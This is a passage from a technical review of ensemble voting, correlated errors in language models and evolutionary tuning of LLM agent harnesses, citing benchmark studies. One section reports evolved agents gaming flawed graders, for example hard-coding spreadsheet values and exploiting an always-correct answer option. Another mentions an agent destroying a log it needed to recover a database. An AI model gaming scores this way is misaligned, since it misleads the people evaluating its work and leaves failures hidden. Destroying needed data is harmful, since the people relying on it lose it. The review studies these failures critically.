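Mean errors at age 60 kept falling as Bullinaria enlarged the ensembles from three members to five and seven. This comparison gives every member 60 years of training, which is reasonable if the members train in parallel or if learning has to wait for new data anyway. But on a single processor, seven networks take seven times as long to train as one.

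To account for this, Bullinaria also measured errors at age 60 divided by the number of members, so an ensemble of seven was measured at age 8.6. Mean errors then improved little beyond three members, and the G1 and G1+G1 ensembles got worse. Many G1 networks had not yet completed a perfect year by that age.

Accounting for the extra computation made very little difference to the very large errors. Failing runs already stood out early, so shorter training hardly changed how many members failed. Ensembles of five or seven therefore still had a clear advantage for avoiding complete failures.

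Under G1 and G1+G1, a single network with declining rates learned more slowly at first than an ensemble of three with fixed rates, but it had fewer errors by age 50. Under the other two schemes, the single network learned faster at first, but the ensemble had fewer errors later.

Bullinaria found that the two remedies together could eliminate the very large errors, but a finite test cannot show that the true rate is zero. The papers do not give the number of ensembles. If he divided each of ten populations of 200 into 28 groups of seven and tested every group on 100 data sets, he ran 28,000 tests. Even if these were independent, finding no failures would be compatible with a true rate of about one in 9,300. The tests are less informative than that because the networks within each population are related.

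The tasks were also simple, and their outputs were easier to vote on than actions would be. Suppose one network steers a vehicle 30 degrees left around an obstacle, another steers 30 degrees right, and a third has failed and steers straight ahead. Both the average and the median would steer the vehicle into the obstacle.

Bullinaria tested both remedies only on the distribution of tasks used in evolution. A different distribution could matter more for an ensemble than for a single network. If each member's failure rate rises from 1% to 10%, the failure rate of a majority vote among three independent members rises about 94-fold, from 0.03% to 2.8%. If each member's failure rate is above 50%, the ensemble is more likely to fail than a single member.

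### Correlated errors in current systems

Recent studies of language models show that failures in real systems can be far from independent. These models are not evolved learners, and their shared training data could give them common errors that Bullinaria's networks would not have. But the studies measure the same problem, often with far more test cases.

The closest comparison comes from N-version programming, in which several programs written separately from the same specification vote on each output. In 1986, Knight and Leveson found that programs written by different people failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They ran 48 programs on a million random inputs, and at least two programs failed on 429 of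 them, compared with about 115 expected under independence.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. The remaining failures mostly fit a pattern in which 18 of the programs fail on the same 419 inputs, and a group fails on those inputs whenever it contains at least two of the 18. That pattern alone predicts an average of 131 failures. Voting could not correct the geometrical mistake that many of the faulty programs shared, which was to compute the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

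Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested programs for 224 problems. Groups of three programs achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability expected if failures were independent, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more strongly on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. If unusual inputs cause rare failures, voting is a less promising way to prevent them.

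Running the same language model several times provides even less protection. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated answers from one model were almost perfectly correlated, and taking the majority of three answers reduced the average loss by only 0.001. Open-weight models from different families had correlations of about 0.6. These correlations are between underlying scores that produce an error when they cross a threshold, not between the errors.

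In their model, the error rate of a very large ensemble approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√ρ)

where a is each member's accuracy, ρ is the correlation between their scores, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With an accuracy of 99% and a correlation of 0.6, the limit is about 0.13%. An unlimited number of such members would therefore fail more than four times as often as three independent ones. The estimate may still be optimistic for rare failures, because the normal distribution makes it unusual for extreme scores to coincide.

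A common way to summarise correlation is the effective number of votes,

n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

where n is the number of members and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine models judging how pairs of sentences relate. The nine were therefore worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of items, almost the same as the best single model's 71.8%, whereas independent judges would have reached about 94%. Shared difficulty explained only 7% of that gap. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the same formula to repeated attempts at mathematics problems, where eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3 count as 2.6 votes. Giving the attempts different reasoning strategies did not solve the problem.

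The effective number of votes can make an ensemble look safer than it is when failures are rare. In the earlier example where a tenth of failures are shared, the correlation is only about 0.1 and three members count as 2.5 votes, but the ensemble fails four times as often as one with three independent members. Designers should therefore count how often members fail together instead of relying on the average correlation.

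Choosing better members does not reliably make their errors more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that more accurate ones were more likely to give the same wrong answer. In the programming study by Nogueira and colleagues, however, stronger models had more distinctive failures. Kim and colleagues measured matching wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, whereas Nogueira and colleagues measured programs failing the same tests.

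The number of possible wrong answers also affects voting. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) points out that the correct answer can win with less than half of the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. They cannot scatter in a task with only two classes, like Bullinaria's circles. Even with more options, models often choose the same wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%.

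## Language-model agents improved by evolutionary search

The voting studies used language models without modifying them. Developers can also improve a system built on a fixed model by evolving its agent harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and code that control what input the model receives and turn its outputs into actions. The main studies of this method are recent preprints, and some of them test methods that they introduce.

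### How a harness evolves

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, describe harness evolution as a loop around a model whose weights never change. One round has four main steps:

1. **Propose.** The algorithm picks an existing harness as the parent. A language model reads records of the parent's attempts at some tasks and writes a change to the harness.
2. **Run.** The agent attempts a set of tasks with the new harness.
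3. **Score.** Automatic tests check whether it completed each task.
4. **Accept.** A rule decides whether the new harness can become a parent in later rounds.

A harness is text and code, and the model that rewrites it is given information about what went wrong. Lessons from the training tasks therefore pass directly into the next generation, including lessons that suit only those tasks. In Bullinaria's experiments, by contrast, the genotype was ten numbers, mutation was random noise, and children inherited nothing that their parent networks had learned.

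These agents also learn much less than Bullinaria's networks did. An agent can respond to an error message during a task, but it normally starts the next task with the same model and harness. Even ReasoningBank, a method that builds up a memory from its training tasks, freezes that memory before testing. HyperAgents comes closest to evolving the learning mechanism, because it can rewrite parts of the procedure that improves the agent, but the agent it produces is also frozen for testing. So none of the agents in the tests below learns from one test task to the next. They are not evolved learners in the strict sense, but selecting them on average scores raises the same problems.

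### Tasks gained and tasks lost

Wang and colleagues compared four evolution methods, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They applied each method to two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex. The methods could change MiniSWE's source code, but only Codex's outer layers, such as prompts and configuration. The two benchmarks were τ³-Banking, which has 97 customer-service tasks, and Terminal-Bench 2, which has 89 command-line tasks. The researchers did one evolutionary run for each of the sixteen combinations of method, harness and benchmark. Every evolved agent and every original agent then attempted each task eight times.

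The study measures average success, the share of all attempts that succeed, and coverage, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in eight attempts. An agent that always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others scores 50% on both. An agent with a 50% chance of completing each task on any attempt also has an average success of 50%, but its expected coverage is 99.6%.

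Average success rose in eleven of the sixteen combinations and coverage in ten. But all sixteen evolved agents lost some tasks that the original agent had covered. In this table, each cell gives the change in average success in percentage points, followed by the numbers of tasks gained and lost:

| Benchmark and harness | AHE | HyperAgents | A-Evolve | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | +5.4 (15, 4) | +5.2 (13, 10) | −1.2 (7, 6) | +0.8 (10, 6) |
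| Banking, Codex | +5.9 (12, 6) | +6.6 (11, 2) | −2.2 (9, 8) | −0.8 (6, 9) |
| Terminal-Bench, MiniSWE | +4.4 (4, 3) | +1.8 (3, 4) | +2.1 (2, 2) | +2.7 (4, 2) |
| Terminal-Bench, Codex | +2.1 (5, 4) | +2.7 (2, 5) | −2.0 (1, 3) | −1.8 (2, 5) |

HyperAgents with MiniSWE shows the problem most clearly. Its average success on the banking tasks rose from 27.4% to 32.6%, but it lost ten of the 53 tasks that the original agent had covered. It gained thirteen others, for a net gain of only three.

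Some of this turnover is probably chance. An agent that completes a task on 10% of attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts. If the same agent took the whole test twice, there would be a 25% chance that it covered this task the first time and "lost" it the second. Testing the original agents a second time would show how much turnover to expect without evolution. Wang and colleagues instead compared the first four attempts with the last four, and on the banking tasks some of the overall changes differed in direction between the two sets.

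Other losses are too large to be due to chance. The original Codex agent completed one banking task in five of eight attempts, but the version evolved with AHE failed all eight. If its true success rate were still 5/8, that would happen in only about one of every 2,600 sets of eight attempts. In the attempt that Wang and colleagues examined, the evolved agent stopped after opening a current account and never dealt with the customer's other requests.

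Changes that help separately can also interfere with each other. Wang and colleagues tested two changes from the HyperAgents harness that had lost ten banking tasks. Adding only the new interface to the bank's tools to the original agent raised average success by 7.0 points, and adding only the new instructions raised it by 4.6 points, but adding both raised it by only 5.2 points. An algorithm that tests changes one at a time would not detect this interference.

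### Regressions and catastrophes

A lost task is a regression, because the new agent does worse on it than the old one, but it need not be a catastrophic failure. A task counts as lost if the agent goes from one success in eight attempts to none, even though it was already failing most of the time. A drop from six successes to one doesn't count, because the agent still solves the task once. The Codex agent evolved with GEPA had this drop on a Terminal-Bench task that required an image-rendering program. Its program worked on the agent's own computer but depended on files missing from the test environment.

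The scores also don't measure how much harm a failure does. In one Terminal-Bench task, the original Codex agent destroyed the log it needed to recover a database. In another, evolved agents confused the letter o with a zero. Each counts as one failed attempt, though losing the only copy of a company's data would be far worse than a typing error.

Failures are also common in these benchmarks. On the banking tasks, even the best of the sixteen evolved agents failed in 63% of attempts. The results are good evidence that an average can hide regressions, but they provide little information about an agent that fails once in a thousand tasks.

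### Transfer to other tasks

Ten of the sixteen evolved agents had higher average success on the held-out part of their own benchmark. Wang and colleagues then tested all sixteen, without further changes, on other benchmarks. Average success and coverage often changed in opposite directions.

The banking agents were also tested on τ²-bench, which has 278 customer-service tasks from shops, airlines and telecommunications companies. Seven of the eight agents lost coverage, but by at most one percentage point, since the original agents already covered more than 96% of the tasks. Average success rose for all four MiniSWE agents, by 0.8 to 2.7 points, and fell for three of the four Codex agents.

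The Terminal-Bench agents were also tested on DeepSWE, which has 113 longer programming tasks. Seven of the eight gained coverage, but all four MiniSWE agents had lower average success. Codex evolved with AHE covered 85.0% of the tasks, up from 77.0%, while its average success stayed at about 45%, so it must have succeeded less often on some tasks that the original agent could do. The evolved version might be better for a user who can try a task eight times and recognise a correct result, but on average it doesn't help someone who gets only one attempt.

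### How much of a score is luck

Each of the sixteen combinations had only one evolutionary run, so another run might have produced a different agent. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how large such differences are. They ran evolution 1,030 times across seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, usually eight times for each combination, and tested each resulting agent 8 or 16 times on tasks not used in its evolution.

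They divided the variance of a reported score into two parts:

variance of score = σ² + τ²

Here σ² is evaluation noise, the variance in one evolved agent's scores across repeats of the same test. τ² is the variance in true quality between agents from different runs of the same method. Averaging repeated tests of each agent reduces only the contribution of σ².

The standard deviation was 1.0 to 4.5 percentage points for evaluation noise and zero to 12.3 points between runs. For comparison, in 171 results that Zeng and colleagues collected from nine papers on agent evolution, the new method typically beat its strongest competitor by 3.4 points. None of those results included a variance estimate.

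The number of runs per method needed to detect a true difference of Δ points is

N ≥ 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (τ² + σ²)/Δ²

At the usual 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. On Terminal-Bench, the scores of single runs, each tested once, had a typical standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Detecting a difference of 3.4 points therefore takes 15.7 × 4.1²/3.4², or 23 runs per method, while detecting a difference of 1.2 points takes 181. With one run per method, the best of four methods came first 33% of the time, compared with 25% for a random guess.

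### Choosing between two candidates

The same noise affects every decision within an evolutionary run. To study those decisions separately, Zeng and colleagues generated 100 skills, which are pages of written advice for the agent, and tested each one repeatedly on 11 Terminal-Bench tasks. A selection rule that used only one attempt with each of two skills picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Rules from two existing methods, including GEPA, used two attempts and were right 48.6% of the time. Language models that judged the full record of an attempt did no better.

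The arithmetic of pass-or-fail scores explains much of this. Suppose one skill leads to success on 55% of attempts and another on 50%. With one attempt each, the better skill scores higher 27.5% of the time and the worse one 22.5%. The remaining half are ties, and if a coin toss settles those, the better skill wins 52.5% of all comparisons.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is recognising improvements, since language models already propose some useful changes. In another set of 100 skills, they estimated the success rate of the best skill for each task. It was 3.4 points higher than chance would produce if all 100 skills were equally good.

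They also report that the best single skill reached 57.5% across ten tasks, against an average of 49.2%. This is weaker evidence because the best skill's figure comes from only 160 attempts, which gives it a standard error of up to 4 points. With an error that large, the best of 100 equally good skills could score nearly 10 points above the average by luck.

### Why the highest noisy score is too high

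This problem arises whenever an algorithm keeps the candidate with the highest score. Suppose candidate i has a true quality qᵢ and a score sᵢ that is right on average but includes random noise. Let b be the candidate with the highest true quality and w the candidate with the highest score. By definition s_w is never lower than s_b, so on average

E[s_w] ≥ E[s_b] = q_b ≥ E[q_w]

On average, the winner's score is at least as high as the best candidate's true quality, and the winner's true quality cannot be higher than the best candidate's. If a worse or equally good candidate sometimes wins by luck, the winner's score is higher on average than its true quality, even though each candidate's score is unbiased.

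The size of the error in the highest score depends on the noise and the number of candidates. If all candidates are equally good and the noise is normally distributed, the highest score is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high with two candidates, 1.03 with four and 2.5 with 100.

When the candidates differ in true quality, part of the winner's lead is real. If true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise in each score has one of 4, the real share of the lead is 2²/(2² + 4²), or 20%. The highest of 20 scores will be about 8.4 points above the average, but the winner will be only about 1.7 points better than average. Averaging 16 tests for each score cuts the noise to 1 point and raises the real share to 80%. The winning score is then about 4.2 points above the average, and the winner's true advantage doubles to about 3.3 points.

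Zeng and colleagues found the same pattern in real runs. During evolution on Terminal-Bench, scores on the 18 tasks used for selection rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they retested the same agents on these tasks, eight times each, the change was between +0.4 and −3.2 points. Luck could account for most of the apparent gain. The noise on the 53 test tasks was typically 3.5 to 4 points, which suggests 6 to 7 points on 18 tasks. One of the two methods, SkillOpt-Lite, compared an initial version with up to three successors. If all four were equally good, picking the one with the highest score would still produce an apparent gain of about 6 to 7 points.

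A lucky score can also stop later progress, because the algorithm compares each new candidate with it. Zeng and colleagues describe runs in which an ordinary candidate happened to score about 80%, and no later candidate could beat it. Averaging 16 attempts per task during selection raised the mean final test score from 61.4% to 64.4%, but required 16 times as much testing. Even 16 attempts per task would often miss failures that occur on one task in a thousand, for the same reasons as with Bullinaria's networks.

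Scoring the agent's behaviour as well as its results takes fewer resources. For example, the score could include whether the agent looks at the error messages from its own tests. In a preliminary analysis by Zeng and colleagues, one such measure had 13 to 57 times less noise variance than pass-or-fail results. But an agent that does more checks does not necessarily complete more tasks.

### Gains from scoring shortcuts

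Some published gains are too large for noise to explain. Zeng and colleagues traced most of the largest gains on twelve benchmarks to flaws in the scoring. On SpreadsheetBench, the scoring program did not calculate formulas, so it treated every formula cell as empty. Evolved agents learned to write the finished numbers instead. Evolution raised the score of GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, by 31.1 points, while adding one sentence telling the original agent to avoid formulas raised it by 29.0.

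In a set of 177 mathematics questions, 85 included the option that one of the other answers was correct but a stronger result could be proved. This option was always right, so an agent could answer those questions without doing any mathematics.

After Zeng and colleagues repaired the scoring, the median gain of the same evolved agents fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. But on HotpotQA, which requires agents to combine facts from several articles, gains of 5.5 to 7.6 points remained because the agents had become better at finding the right articles. Agents also made large gains on benchmarks where no shortcut was found. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, two methods gained 16 to 32 points with some models, largely because the original agent kept only its last two steps in memory.

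Evolutionary search easily selects shortcuts because they improve the score on many tasks at once, which makes the improvement easier to distinguish from noise. Shortcuts can also create failures that the benchmark does not measure. For example, a spreadsheet with fixed numbers instead of formulas gives the right answer today, but it will be wrong, without warning, as soon as someone changes an input.

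### Protecting tasks the agent already does well

One way to limit regressions is to check for them before accepting a change. Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, compare each new harness with its parent task by task. If Δₜ is the change in success rate on task t, the two main quantities are

g = Σ Δₜ and R = Σ max(0, −Δₜ)

Here g is the net gain and R is the total of the losses alone. A new harness can enter the population if g is positive and R is below a set limit, so large gains cannot make up for losses above that limit. A language model also reviews the evidence. Before the harness can guide later rounds, the algorithm tests it again and repeats the tasks that its ancestors could do.

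The repeated tests matter because noise makes R look worse. Suppose a new harness is exactly as good as its parent, and each completes a task half the time. With three attempts each, the new one will appear to lose 0.16 of that task on average. Chance gains on other tasks do not cancel this loss, because R ignores gains. With twenty such tasks, the apparent loss averages about three tasks.

DarwinX raised average success on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 75.5% to 83.2% with the same model, GPT-5.5. Of the 88 tasks with results for both versions, success rose on 36, stayed the same on 43 and fell on 9. The rule therefore did not prevent all regressions, though some of the nine may be noise. Evolution used these tasks, so the result does not show how the agent would do on new ones.

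The evidence on new tasks is mixed. On TerminalWorld, another command-line benchmark, the score on the tasks used for selection reached 100% during evolution. With the model Opus 4.8, the evolved agent completed 28 of 41 new tasks and the original agent completed 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

In a larger test, the agent evolved on artificial tasks and then attempted 1,260 separate tasks in web applications. Its success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting attempts that broke the rules as failures, and it improved in all ten applications. But much of the gain may have come from correcting a poor starting point, because the original agent was a coding agent adapted to use a browser, and another harness with the same model already reached 86.1%. Zhang and colleagues work at Salesforce and tested their method on the company's own agent. They did not test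 the parts of DarwinX separately, so it is unknown how much the regression check contributed.

As Wang and colleagues describe it, GEPA finds the harnesses that score best on at least one task, removes redundant ones, and favors parents that are best on many tasks. This is a form of Pareto selection that treats each task as a separate objective. Like lexicase selection, it can keep a specialist that solves a rare task but has a poor average score.

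Keeping specialists as parents does not ensure that the final agent has all their abilities. In the sixteen-way comparison, the GEPA agents lost between two and nine tasks, about as many as the others. With one attempt per task, a harness can also be ranked best at a task because of one lucky success.

Wang and colleagues used their findings to revise A-Evolve, the method with the worst average results. Their version, AGE, selects the parent with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of the one with fewer regressions. It prompts the model to base changes on recorded behaviour and preserve what already works. It accepts a new harness if the score is higher, or if the score is unchanged and the agent costs less to run.

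| Benchmark and harness | A-Evolve, average success | AGE, average success | Tasks lost, A-Evolve | Tasks lost, AGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE | 26.3% | 34.0% | 6 | 2 |
| Banking, Codex | 28.1% | 38.1% | 8 | 5 |
| Terminal-Bench, MiniSWE | 68.0% | 71.8% | 2 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench, Codex | 68.0% | 73.5% | 3 | 1 |

AGE also had higher average success than the other three methods in all four settings, but it led the best of them by only 0.9 to 1.6 points. The comparison used one run per setting, which is far too few to establish such a small lead, judging by Zeng and colleagues' figures. Wang and colleagues had also studied runs on the same two benchmarks before designing AGE. AGE's rules still depend mainly on the average, since regressions count only when scores are tied. Each score comes from a single attempt at 19 or 20 tasks.

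### When strict acceptance removes useful variants

Stricter rules can also eliminate useful harnesses. Wang and colleagues took four harnesses, including the original, from each of their sixteen runs and replayed the acceptance decisions. The methods' own rules kept the best of the four in fifteen runs. A stricter rule, which required a higher average and allowed a mean loss of at most 5 percentage points per task, kept the best in only six. In three of those six runs, the best harness was the original, which both rules always kept.

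The comparison is less one-sided than it looks. Three of the four methods accept every harness that completes its tests, so they had little chance of discarding the best one. Picking at random from the surviving harnesses would have found the best one about 30% of the time under the original rules and 28% under the stricter one. The stricter rule also used only two attempts per task, so noise probably caused some of its mistakes.

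Flageat and colleagues had the same problem with their brittle walking robots. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a very strict rule can stop progress before different lineages develop useful specialities. DarwinX therefore keeps rejected harnesses in its archive so that later combinations can still use their changes. On TerminalWorld, four specialists completed between 24 and 27 of the 41 new tasks, and a harness that combined their changes completed 28. But in the web applications, the algorithm rejected every combination it tried.
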